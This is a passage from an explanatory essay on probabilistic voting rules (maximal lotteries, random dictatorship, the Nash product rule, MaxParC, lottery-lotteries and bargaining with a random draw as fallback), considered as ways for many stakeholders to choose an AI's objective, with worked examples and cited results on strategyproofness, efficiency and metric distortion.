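Many theorists like the rule despite these results, largely because *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) showed that only maximal lotteries satisfy two consistency requirements.

Population-consistency requires that if two groups vote separately and the rule allows the same lottery for both, it also allows that lottery when they pool their ballots. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the pooled margins are a weighted average of the separate ones, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group can't lose on average in the combined group.

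Composition-consistency restricts how a rule treats near-copies of an option. Suppose c in the cycle profile comes in two versions, c1 and c2, which everyone ranks next to each other. Adding a version must not change the chances of a and b, and the rule must divide c's probability between the versions in the same proportions as if they were the only two options. Suppose also that seven of the twelve people prefer c1 to c2, but only one of the five who rank c highest does. The maximal lottery gives c1 the whole 1/2, because c1 wins the majority vote between the versions. Random dictatorship gives c1 a 1/12 chance and c2 a 4/12 chance, although it would favour c1 by 7 to 5 if these were the only two options. It fails the condition because it divides c's probability using the preferences of only the five people who rank c highest, rather than all twelve.

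This could matter a lot when choosing an AI's objective, because the list may include many drafts of the same basic proposal. Both rules stop people from raising a proposal's total chance of being chosen by submitting more drafts of it, but maximal lotteries also let everyone help decide which draft is best.

The theorem has some background conditions, the most important being that the rule must nearly always produce a single lottery. Under these conditions, no deterministic rule can meet both requirements. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from shares of an idealised population to any finite number of voters and weakens some of its assumptions. It also lists the effects of dropping a condition. For example, if the rule didn't have to produce a single lottery, a rule that allows every lottery in every case would qualify. The theorem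 also needs an unlimited supply of possible options, because other rules can meet the requirements when the supply is finite.

Maximal lotteries are also consistent across agendas, in that a lottery stays maximal after an option with zero probability is removed. In an example from Brandl and Brandt's work on Arrow's theorem, a hundred delegates rank four budget proposals, and the maximal lottery assigns the proposals probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0. If the fourth proposal is withdrawn, the other three probabilities stay the same.

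That work derives maximal lotteries from Arrow's conditions, but it assumes that people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result. Someone in the larger group of the compromise profile might have to choose between C for certain and the random dictatorship draw, which has a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of B. The draw gives this person something better than C six times out of ten, so under this assumption they must prefer it, even though its expected utility is only 0.6 and C's is 0.9. This conflict arises because the comparison depends only on the person's ranking, so the result would be the same if C were worth 0.1 or 0.999.

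Brandl and Brandt proved that, with at least four options and a sufficiently rich range of possible preferences, this assumption about how people compare lotteries is necessary for any method that meets Arrow's efficiency and independence conditions and treats people alike. If people maximise expected utility, such a method exists only when each person sorts the options into good and bad and is indifferent between options in the same class. The method is then approval voting, which counts how many people consider each option good.

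To defend the assumption, they cite a 2018 study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, whose experiments found significant evidence that people do compare lotteries this way, even when it makes their preferences cyclic. But this is evidence about how people choose, and someone facing a draw over an AI's objective has good reason to care how bad a bad result would be. The consistency theorem requires no assumption about how people compare lotteries, so it is the better argument for a designer who accepts expected utility.

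### Lying, and support that backfires

In the cycle profile, one of the five people who rank c, a, b can gain by reporting a, c, b. This cuts c's margin over a from 4/12 to 2/12, and the maximal lottery then gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The probability of that person's favourite, c, rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and the probability of their least favourite, b, falls from 1/3 to 1/5. They gain whatever their utilities are, so the rule fails even the weaker standard of strategyproofness that Brandt and Lederer study.

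Strangely, c does better when someone ranks it lower. The general problem is a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that more support should never hurt an option. Suppose one of those five people had honestly ranked c, b, a. The margin of a over b would be 4/12, and the lottery would give a, b and c chances of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. If a's supporters then persuade this person that a is better than b, the margin of a over b grows to 6/12, as in the original profile, but a's chance falls from 1/5 to 1/6 while c's rises from 2/5 to 1/2.

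Under the shortcut for three-way cycles, c's probability is proportional to a's margin over b. If that margin grows, a would beat the old lottery, so the probabilities have to shift towards c, the only option that beats a. A public campaign for one AI objective could therefore help a rival, and its organisers might be unable to foresee this.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences when there is a Condorcet winner, provided that people compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result. If no option wins or ties every majority comparison, and every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot, somebody can always gain by lying. In their simulations with up to six options, the share of profiles in which somebody could gain soon approached the share without a Condorcet winner as the number of voters grew.

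The positive result is weaker for people who maximise expected utility. Suppose three people rank x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, x, y. Option x beats both others by 2 to 1 and wins for certain. If the second person instead reports y, z, x, the majorities form a cycle and each option has a one-third chance. The second person gains from this misreport if, on a scale where z is worth 0, they value x less than half as much as y.

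### How often chance comes into it

When the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, a maximal lottery involves chance only if there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated 501 voters and treated every possible division of them among the rankings as equally likely. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report a simulation with 15 voters whose preferences came from a spatial model of the kind common in political science.

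| Simulation | Options | Profiles where one option wins for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 501 voters, all divisions equally likely | 5 | 75.2% |
| 501 voters, all divisions equally likely | 11 | 48.3% |
| 501 voters, all divisions equally likely | 21 | 30.9% |
| 15 voters, spatial model | 3 | 98% |
| 15 voters, spatial model | 50 | 59% |

Even with 21 options and 501 voters, an average of only 2.87 options had any chance of being chosen. The figures for 501 voters probably overstate how often the rule would randomise in practice, because real preferences have more structure. In a 2011 survey of 37 empirical studies, William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley concluded that majority circles can happen but are probably not widespread. However, most evidence about real voting comes from elections, and a list of possible AI objectives could be much longer than a list of candidates.

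Random dictatorship, by contrast, uses chance whenever first choices differ. Someone who dislikes leaving important matters to chance may therefore prefer maximal lotteries. But maximal lotteries are a poor choice for someone who wants to use chance to give minorities a share of influence, because most of the time they are just majority rule.

Data on language models illustrate the problem. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The options were the models themselves, and the maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for certain. When the researchers split the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt, this choice did markedly worse in some groups than in others. They proposed choosing the lottery whose worst result in any group is as good as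 possible, and this spread the probability over four models. (The same majority game also underlies Nash learning from human feedback, a method of training language models.)

Khalaf and colleagues also constructed an example in which a small change in the population greatly changes the lottery. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers have the same preferences and margins, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. If 51 per cent of the voters are English speakers, model 1 is chosen with certainty. If 49 per cent are, models 1 and 3 each have a chance of about 0.495, and model 2 gets the remaining 0.01.

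### Distortion when preferences are distances

Another way to judge rules that use only rankings is by how much welfare they can lose in the worst case. Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues introduced a version of this measure, called metric distortion, in 2015. It treats people and options as points in a space and measures how bad an option is for a person by the distance between them. The rule receives each person's ranking of the options from nearest to farthest, but not the distances. Its metric distortion is the expected total distance from people to the option it picks, divided by the lowest total distance that any option could achieve, for the worst arrangement of points that fits the rankings, so a perfect rule would score 1.

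An example with two voters, Ann and Ben, shows why chance helps. Ann votes for x and Ben for y, and the two options are 2 apart. If the rule picks x, Ben may be exactly at y and Ann halfway between the options. Then the total distance from the voters is 1 + 2 = 3 for x and only 1 for y, a ratio of 3. If the rule picks y, the ratio could also be 3, with the positions reversed. A fair coin gives an expected total distance of 2 in either case, so its ratio is 2.

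No rule without chance can therefore do better than 3, and in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found one that scores 3. Random dictatorship scores 3 − 2/n with n people, which is 2 for Ann and Ben but 2.98 for a hundred people. In a large group, it is hardly better than the best rule without chance. Maximal lotteries also score 3. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), no rule that uses only the majority margins can do better.

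In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), Moses Charikar and three colleagues were the first to get distortion below 3 for groups of any size. They mixed maximal lotteries with a new rule, RaDiUS, which draws a person at random and picks that person's favourite from a shortlist of options that do well in majority votes. The mixture works because RaDiUS performs best in the cases where maximal lotteries perform worst.

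Several papers improved on this in 2026. Fabian Frank, in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026), and Qilin Ye independently mixed maximal lotteries half and half with a rule that lets voters gradually veto options. Shah's *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), by Cai, Frank and colleagues, use a single lottery instead. The main ideas in the analysis by Cai and colleagues came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) achieves a distortion below 3 by drawing between just two options.

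| Rule | Metric distortion at most |
|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, n people | 3 − 2/n |
| Best rule without chance | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 3 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with RaDiUS | 2.753 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with a veto rule | 2.5 |
| *Draw, Then Draw* | 2.1441 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2.1248 |

There is little left to gain, since no rule based on rankings can guarantee less than 2.11264.

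The newest rules are related to both maximal lotteries and random dictatorship. In the game behind maximal lotteries, each player names one option. Cai and colleagues start from a game in which one player draws k options from a lottery, the other names a single option, and a random voter picks their favorite from all k + 1 options. With k = 1, the first player's best lottery is a maximal lottery, and as k grows, it approaches random dictatorship. With k = 2, the metric distortion falls to 7/3. In the cycle profile, this rule gives a, b and c chances of about 0.23, 0.28 and 0.49, each between its values under maximal lotteries and random dictatorship. In the compromise profile, it gives A a 0.8 chance and B a 0.2 chance, so the smaller group gets something, but C still has no chance.

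A low metric distortion does not protect against this failure, because the compromise profile cannot arise in the metric model. Suppose we treat the utility a person loses by not getting their favourite as a distance. Then the larger group is at A, the smaller group is at B, and both are 0.1 away from C. That would put A and B at most 0.2 apart, but each group is at distance 1 from the other's favourite. The total cost is 40 for A, 48 for random dictatorship and 10 for C, so the ratios are 4 and 4.8, well above the supposed maximum of 3. Cai and colleagues point out that without the assumption about distances, distortion has no upper limit in general, and it grows with the number of options even if everyone's utilities are on the same scale.

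## Rules that guarantee each group a share and still choose compromises

Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries both fail to choose C in the compromise profile. The rules below are designed to give the smaller group real weight and still choose C. They all need more information than a ranking provides, and most reward some kinds of lying.

### The Nash product rule

The procedure has four steps:

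1. Each stakeholder gives every option a utility of zero or more.
2. For any lottery, work out each person's expected utility.
3. Multiply these numbers together, with one factor per person.
4. Choose the lottery with the highest product, and draw from it.

*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) calls this rule the Nash Lottery because it adapts John Nash's theory of bargaining. The rule protects minorities because choosing A for certain would give forty people a utility of zero, which would make the product of everyone's utilities zero.

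Suppose first that only A and B are available, and let p be the probability of A. The product is p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰. Its logarithm, 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), is easier to maximise and has slope 60/p − 40/(1 − p). The slope is zero at p = 0.6, so the rule gives A a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance, as random dictatorship does.

Now add C, and suppose it is worth c to everyone. Take any lottery, and write U for a person's expected utility from it and u(x) for the utility they give option x. Shifting a tiny probability ε from the lottery as a whole to x changes their expected utility by ε(u(x) − U), and the logarithm of it by about ε(u(x)/U − 1). A lottery is therefore best exactly when, for every option x, the average of u(x)/U over all stakeholders is at most 1. (Checking small shifts is enough, because the sum of logarithms is concave and has no lesser peaks.)

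If the lottery picks C for certain, U is c for everyone. The average is then 0.6/c for option A and 0.4/c for option B. Both averages are at most 1 exactly when c is at least 0.6. In the compromise profile c is 0.9, so the rule picks C for certain.

| Value of C to everyone | A | B | C | Larger group's expected utility | Smaller group's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
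| 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the two groups value C differently, the same test gives C for certain when C is worth at least 0.6 to the larger group and at least 0.4 to the smaller one, that is, when nobody would prefer random dictatorship to C.

The test also shows that a share s of the people can guarantee an option x a probability of at least s, however everyone else votes. If they give x a utility of 1 and everything else 0, their U is the probability of x, so the test requires s divided by that probability to be at most 1. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only function of people's expected utilities that gives groups power in proportion to their size in this way.

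The result is much better for Zeckhauser's club, where the maximal lottery chose a musical that hardly anyone wanted. If the football fans and ballet lovers place almost no value on the musical, and the one person who wants it values nothing else, the probabilities are about 50/101 for football, 50/101 for ballet and 1/101 for the musical.

### Where to put zero

Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same lottery still wins. The Nash product rule therefore works without assuming that one person's 1 is worth as much as another's, which is an advantage over adding utilities, but its result does depend on where each person's zero is set.

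Suppose someone adds a terrible objective, D, to the choice between A and B, and the designer rescales everyone's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0. The larger group thinks D is much worse than B, so its utilities become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for D. The smaller group thinks A and D are equally bad. The rule now gives A a probability of only 0.20 and B 0.80, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and D has no chance of being chosen. The larger group has lost most of its influence because rescaling raised its utility for B from 0 to 0.5.

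*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) lists immunity to added bad options among the rule's strengths, but this holds only if people keep their other ratings the same. A designer would need to decide before the vote what a rating of zero means, for example "no better than having no such system", and apply that meaning to everyone. In bargaining theory, zero is what each party gets if negotiations fail.

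### Lying under the Nash product rule

By Hylland's theorem, a rule that responds to utilities in this way can't be strategyproof. Suppose all sixty members of the larger group claim that C is worth only 0.2 to them. The rule then gives A and C a probability of 50 per cent each. The larger group's true expected utility rises from 0.90 to 0.95, while the smaller group's falls from 0.90 to 0.45. If the smaller group makes the same claim, the probabilities return to 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, and both groups lose a compromise that was worth 0.90 to each of them.

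Heitzig and colleagues prove that in profiles of this kind the compromise also wins in a certain strategic equilibrium, a set of ballots that nobody gains by departing from. In the compromise profile, C still wins if the groups claim it is worth barely more than 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, and neither could then gain much by claiming a lower value. But it seems optimistic to expect large groups to find those numbers, especially if each is unsure of the other's size.

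They list three other drawbacks: nobody knows how to compute the result with pen and paper, raising one option's rating can increase another option's chance of winning, and the rule uses more randomness than their own alternative, MaxParC.

### Fair mixing with approval ballots

People may find it hard to put a number on every option. On an approval ballot, they only mark which options are acceptable. In the theory, each approved option is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0, so a person's expected utility is their chance of getting an option they approve. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply, because people are indifferent among the options they approve.

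Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong began the study of these rules in a paper published in 2005, and Haris Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin continued it in 2019 under the name of fair mixing. With a hundred people, the main guarantees are:

- Individual fair share: everyone has at least a 1/100 chance of getting an option they approve.
- Group fair share: for any k people, the options that at least one of them approves have a total probability of at least k/100.
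- Average fair share: if k people all approve some option, their average chance of getting something they approve is at least k/100.
- Core fair share: no k people could take k/100 of the probability, spread it over the options as they liked, and all be better off than they are now.

The individual guarantee is very weak. If 99 people approve only x and one approves only y, choosing between x and y with a fair coin satisfies it. Group fair share rules this out, but most of a group may still dislike the options that count towards its share. Average fair share fixes this for groups whose members all approve the same option.

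The Nash product rule satisfies all four, and it is the only rule known to satisfy the last two. Average fair share follows from the test above. If k people approve x, their values of 1/U add up to at most 100, so their average U must be at least k/100.

A much simpler rule, the conditional utilitarian rule, draws a ballot at random and picks the option on it with the most approvals overall. If everyone in the compromise profile approves C as well as their favourite, the rule picks C for certain. It satisfies group fair share but can fall far short of average fair share. Aziz and four colleagues examined another rule in 2025. It repeatedly takes the option approved by the most unassigned people, assigns those people to it, and gives it their share of the probability. Anyone can check the result by hand, and a group whose members all approve some option always gets at least half of its average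 fair share.

### Efficiency, honesty and a share for everyone

A lottery can give every group its fair share and still be worse for everyone than another lottery. Suppose six people each approve two options: {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, e}. An equal draw among c, d and e gives each person a 1/3 chance of an option they approve, while a coin toss between a and b gives each person a 1/2 chance. The equal draw is ex post efficient, because no option it can select could be replaced by another that helps someone without hurting anyone else. It is not ex ante efficient, because the coin toss gives everyone a better chance.

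In 2021, Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Dominik Peters and Christian Stricker proved that no rule for approval ballots can be ex ante efficient, be strategyproof, and guarantee everyone a positive share, meaning some chance, however small, of an option they approve. The theorem holds for at least six people and four options. They found the proof, which uses 386 different profiles, with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the rule must also treat all people equally and all options equally, five people are enough and the proof is much simpler. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had already proved a weaker version, which also required equal treatment and a full individual fair share, and held only for at least 17 options.

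Any two of the three properties are compatible:

| Rule for approval ballots | Ex ante efficient | Strategyproof | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the most approvals | Yes | Yes | None |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | No | Yes | Group fair share |
| Maximise the lowest expected utility | Yes | No | Individual fair share |
| Nash product rule | Yes | No | Average and core fair share |

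The conditional utilitarian rule has all three properties when there are at most three options or at most four people. A designer could therefore avoid the conflict by narrowing the list to three objectives before the vote, but this gives a lot of power to whoever narrows the list.

The guarantee of honesty also requires people to be indifferent among the options they approve, and in the compromise profile they aren't. Suppose everyone approves C, and then one member of the smaller group withdraws their approval. C still has 99 approvals, so 99 ballots lead to C and one leads to B. The defector's expected utility rises from 0.9 to 0.901, but each member of the larger group loses 0.009. Everyone has the same incentive to defect, and if everyone does, the result is random dictatorship again.

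### Making approval conditional

Heitzig and Forest Simmons designed MaxParC (short for Maximal Partial Consensus) to stop this free riding. They took the idea from Mark Granovetter's threshold model of social mobilisation, in which people join in once enough others have. The steps are:

1. Each person rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means "I approve this option if fewer than 13 per cent of voters do not approve it."
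2. For each option, sort the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest. Find the first ballot whose rating is greater than the percentage of ballots with lower ratings. That ballot and all those after it approve the option.
3. Draw a ballot at random. Among the options it approves, the one with the most approvals wins.

If everybody gives C a rating above zero, everybody approves it and it wins for certain. Suppose all hundred people rate C at 1, and one member of the smaller group then lowers their rating to 0. A rating of 1 counts as approval only if fewer than 1 per cent of voters refuse C. Exactly 1 per cent now refuse it, so the other 99 approvals lapse. The draw is between A and B again, and that person's expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

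This protection depends on people setting their ratings low. If the others had rated C at 50, their approvals would have survived and the defector would have gained, as under the conditional utilitarian rule. But if ratings are very low, one stubborn person can block the compromise. If three people in a hundred sincerely hate C, the others must rate it above 3 for it to keep any approvals. People therefore have to guess how many others will refuse before they choose a rating, which could be difficult with millions of stakeholders.

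The rule can also find a compromise within part of the population. Suppose three groups make up 55, 25 and 20 per cent of voters, each with its own favourite, and the first two like a fourth option almost as much as their favourites. Both MaxParC and the Nash product rule can give that option an 80 per cent chance of being chosen and the third group's favourite a 20 per cent chance. Plurality voting would choose the largest group's favourite with certainty.

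Heitzig and Simmons tested both rules on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. They measured satisfaction on a scale from 0 per cent for a voter's worst option to 100 per cent for the best.

| Rule | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, score and instant-runoff voting | About 67% |
| MaxParC | 61% |
| Nash product rule | 61% |
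| Random dictatorship | 57% |

Most simulated voters preferred the results of majority-based methods, as expected, since majorities win under them. The average voter lost little by switching from score voting to MaxParC, compared with the inequality the switch avoided. In more than three quarters of cases, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under score voting was at least seven times this loss. These results depend on the researchers' models of how preferences are distributed, which affected most outcomes more than voters' behaviour did.

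MaxParC left less to chance than the Nash product rule. Its most likely option had an average probability of about 65 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the Nash product rule. Even 65 per cent leaves a lot to chance in a single decision, and Heitzig and colleagues recommend these rules only for frequent decisions that are not momentous.

Their 2024 paper adds an experiment in which people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose between MaxParC and plurality voting for dividing real money. A sizable fraction preferred MaxParC, but people in the majority strongly preferred majority-based methods. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's page on *vodle*, an app that uses the rule, most participants in what is probably the same experiment understood the method well, and almost half preferred it to majority rule.

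### Letting lotteries stand as candidates

In *Voting Theory Introduction*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) suggests a different repair, which he presents as an improvement on maximal lotteries. It keeps majority voting but makes every possible lottery over the options a candidate, and people vote between lotteries by expected utility. A lottery-lottery is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. It is maximal if, when we draw one lottery from it and one from any rival lottery-lottery, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. To make the final choice, we draw a lottery from a maximal lottery-lottery, then draw an option from that lottery.

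In Garrabrant's example, three people each want to be leader and value anyone else's leadership at 0. Each values having no leader at, say, 0.2. Having no leader beats any given leader by 2 votes to 1, so a maximal lottery chooses it for certain, although all three would prefer an equal draw among themselves. If lotteries can also be candidates, the equal draw beats having no leader by 3 to 0. But it loses 2 to 1 to a coin toss between two of the three people, and other lotteries beat that coin toss. The rule has to randomise over lotteries because of cycles like this one.

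The new rule is still majority rule, so 51 per cent of voters can impose their favourite, and A still wins for certain in the compromise profile. One could modify the rule to admit only lotteries that everyone finds at least as good as random dictatorship. The larger group would then vote for a 5/9 chance of A and a 4/9 chance of C, which is worth 0.96 to its own members and 0.40 to the smaller group, so the minority would keep its guaranteed share but the majority would get all the benefit of the compromise.

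Garrabrant conjectured that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. The minimax argument for ordinary maximal lotteries also works for any finite list of lotteries, such as those whose probabilities are whole percentages. If the number of voters is odd and their utilities have no special coincidences, the solution for such a list is also unique. The argument fails for the infinite set of all lotteries because a tiny change in a lottery can flip a person's vote. Garrabrant's post *Open Problem in Voting Theory* describes a computation for three voters and three options. When the lotteries' probabilities were limited to multiples of 1/30, the options' final probabilities were 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323. With multiples of 1/40, they were 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320, so they appeared to be converging.

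The conjecture is false, however. A reader of the post found a counterexample, mostly with AI, and checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. It has three options and 25 voters:

| Voters | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No maximal lottery-lottery exists for these voters. Another reader sketched a proof that one does exist when utilities are spread smoothly across a very large population. A weaker definition, which only requires that a lottery-lottery not lose more than half the time, also guarantees that one exists. But then a unanimous favourite might be chosen only half the time.

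In 2024 the pseudonymous blogger lorxus proved that a solution exists for a "geometric" version, which compares lottery-lotteries by the geometric mean of people's expected utilities. Maximising a geometric mean is the same as maximising a product, so this is the Nash product rule with an extra layer of lotteries. The proof is easy because the product changes smoothly as the probabilities change. There can be several solutions, since many lottery-lotteries can lead to the same final probabilities, and different final probabilities can give the same highest product. But each person's expected utility is the same in every solution, because if two lotteries tied for the highest product and gave somebody different expected utilities, an even mixture of the two would have a higher product.

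## Bargaining with a random draw as the fallback

Random dictatorship never picks C in the compromise profile because nobody puts C first. A designer can keep the draw and still give C a good chance by letting people negotiate beforehand. The stakeholders, or computer models of them, learn their weights in the draw and have until a deadline to agree on an objective for the AI. If they don't agree, the designer draws one person to decide. Bargaining theorists call this fallback the disagreement point.

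In the compromise profile, the fallback is worth 0.6 to each member of the larger group and 0.4 to each member of the smaller one. C is worth 0.9 to everybody, so both groups gain by agreeing on it.

Other deals also beat the draw for both groups, including some lotteries between C and one group's favourite. Bargaining theory's standard way to choose one deal is the Nash product rule, which measures everyone's gain over the fallback, here the draw, and picks the deal with the highest product of gains. In this case, that deal is C with probability 1.

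Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the fallback affects the result in two ways. Nobody will accept a deal that is worse for them than the fallback, and a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position.

*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) studies two parties who know that if talks fail, a fair coin will pick one of them to decide. Neither party will accept less than the draw is worth to them, so they can discard every bargain that gives either of them less. A draw limited to the remaining bargains is worth more to both, which rules out further bargains, and so on until only one is left. With two equal groups and the utilities of the compromise profile, the first three draws are worth 0.5, 0.72 and 0.82 to each side, and the process converges on C. But if talks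 fail, the parties still face the original draw, because the later draws are only steps in the argument.

Bargaining can't help if A and B are the only options, because then no deal is better for both sides than the draw. It is also hard to organise for millions of people, since a single holdout can force the draw. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) instead proposes that random pairs of people bargain one after another, each pair using the previous pair's result as its fallback. When the options lie on a line or a grid, the result's expected total distance from people's favourites is never greater than under random dictatorship.

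### The moral parliament

The best-known version of bargaining with a random draw as the fallback comes from moral philosophy. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

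Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, or how likely they think it is to be true, so a theory with 40 per cent credence gets 40 delegates out of 100. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They expect proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord don't call this "random dictator" because the winning vote may be for a compromise rather than anyone's favourite.

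Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of the delegates in her parliament care only about human welfare and want the pie. Thirty also care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty hold that eating pork is always wrong. Most delegates have a strong reason to bargain against the pie, and ten have one to bargain against the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

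Trading helps most when different issues matter under different theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two theories with equal credence that disagree about two decisions. Each theory assigns a value of 10 to both decisions going as it recommends and −10 to both going against it. If a fair coin settles each decision, the expected value is 0 under both theories. If each decision instead follows the theory under which it matters more, the result is worth 9 under both.

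The delegates can only make this trade if they consider both decisions at once. According to Newberry and Ord, separate votes can miss good trades and can run in a circle, like the majorities in the cycle profile, but a single vote on everything may be too complicated for anyone to work out.

In both Bostrom's proposal and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning will match its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins and no draw is held. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk of choosing something that hardly any delegate supports. Since the delegates are imaginary, a philosopher can stipulate that they don't know the real rule. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would realize they were being deceived.

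This is a serious problem if the delegates stand for people who share an AI. In the compromise profile, delegates who expect a draw would all vote for C. But if the larger group knows that the most votes win, it can refuse to bargain and get A for certain, which its members value at 1, compared with 0.9 for C. The value of the smaller group's fallback then drops from 0.4 to 0. An AI might hide this rule from simulated delegates, but the people they represent would need to know it before they could sensibly agree to it. A designer who wants to give minorities this kind of bargaining power should therefore be prepared to hold the draw.

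The allocation of delegates also now depends on head counts instead of one person's credences, so somebody has to decide who counts. People may lie about what they want to get a delegate who bargains harder. Deals have to be binding, because anyone who has agreed to C can gain slightly by voting for their own favourite, as under the conditional utilitarian rule.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, even when only one person is uncertain between moral theories, bargaining is worse than at least one way of putting the theories on a common scale and maximising expected moral value. One of their objections is that, under bargaining, splitting a charity budget between two causes can count as no better than drawing lots for the whole budget.

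### Using the draw to set a common scale

Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, proposed using random dictatorship as a benchmark for rescaling people's utilities, so that one person's large numbers don't outweigh everyone else's. The AI then adds up the rescaled utilities, without any bargaining or actual draw.

For each stakeholder i, let pᵢ be their weight in the draw, Mᵢ their expected utility if the AI did exactly what they wanted, and Rᵢ their expected utility from random dictatorship. The AI chooses the option x with the highest total of

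pᵢ × uᵢ(x) / (Mᵢ − Rᵢ)

over all stakeholders. The most that anyone could gain over the draw therefore counts as one unit, before weighting. (If Mᵢ equals Rᵢ, every possible winner of the draw would choose something i likes best, so the AI picks from those options using the other people's utilities.)

In the compromise profile, the gap between M and R is 0.4 for the larger group and 0.6 for the smaller one. A scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, B scores 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and C wins with 0.9 times the sum of those scores, or 1.95.

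The method is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether one person's 1 is worth as much as another's. The result also stays the same if someone adds a copy of an existing option or a terrible option that nobody would choose. Under the Nash product rule, adding a terrible option can change the result if it moves people's zeros.

The method can also select a second choice that many people share. Armstrong considers n people with equal weights. Each has a different favourite, which they value at 1, and all have the same second choice, which they value at 1/2. They value everything else at 0. The second choice scores n/2 times as much as any favourite, so it wins when n is greater than 2.

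Armstrong himself objected that the method counts a group's size twice. A large group has more weight, and it also has a smaller gap between M and R, because the draw is already likely to pick its favourite. In the compromise profile, A outscores B by 2.25 to 1, although the groups differ in size by only 1.5 to 1. If two groups make up 90 and 10 per cent of the population and each values the other's favourite at 0, the ratio is 81 to 1. Armstrong considered replacing the weights with their square roots, but found that such fixes can make the result jump when a weight or a preference changes slightly.

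Because of this double counting, the method doesn't guarantee anyone the value of the draw. If C were worth 0.65 to everyone, it would score 1.41 and lose to A. The smaller group would get 0, although the draw is worth 0.4 to its members and both groups would prefer C to the draw.

The replies to the post raise two further problems. One arises if the AI fixes the scale while it is unsure how big the universe is, and then learns that the universe is enormous. A moral theory that values total happiness would then have far more at stake than the scale allowed for, and would dominate nearly every decision. Setting a separate scale for each possible size avoids this, but gives the theory less weight in large universes, where it has the most at stake.

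The other problem is spoiling, where a stakeholder names an option in the imaginary draw just to make the draw worse for others. This lowers the others' R, which widens their gap and reduces their influence. Stakeholders can therefore gain by lying under Armstrong's method, which they can't under random dictatorship. Suppose the compromise profile also includes an option D, worth −10 to the larger group and 0.99 to the smaller one. If everyone in the smaller group names D instead of B, the larger group's gap grows from 0.4 to 4.4. C still wins, but without C on the list, B would now beat A by 0.66 to 0.14.

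### How the fallback rewards harm

A stakeholder who actually wants something like D gets this advantage without lying. When the draw is the fallback for bargaining, the advantage can be large enough to make the procedure dangerous.

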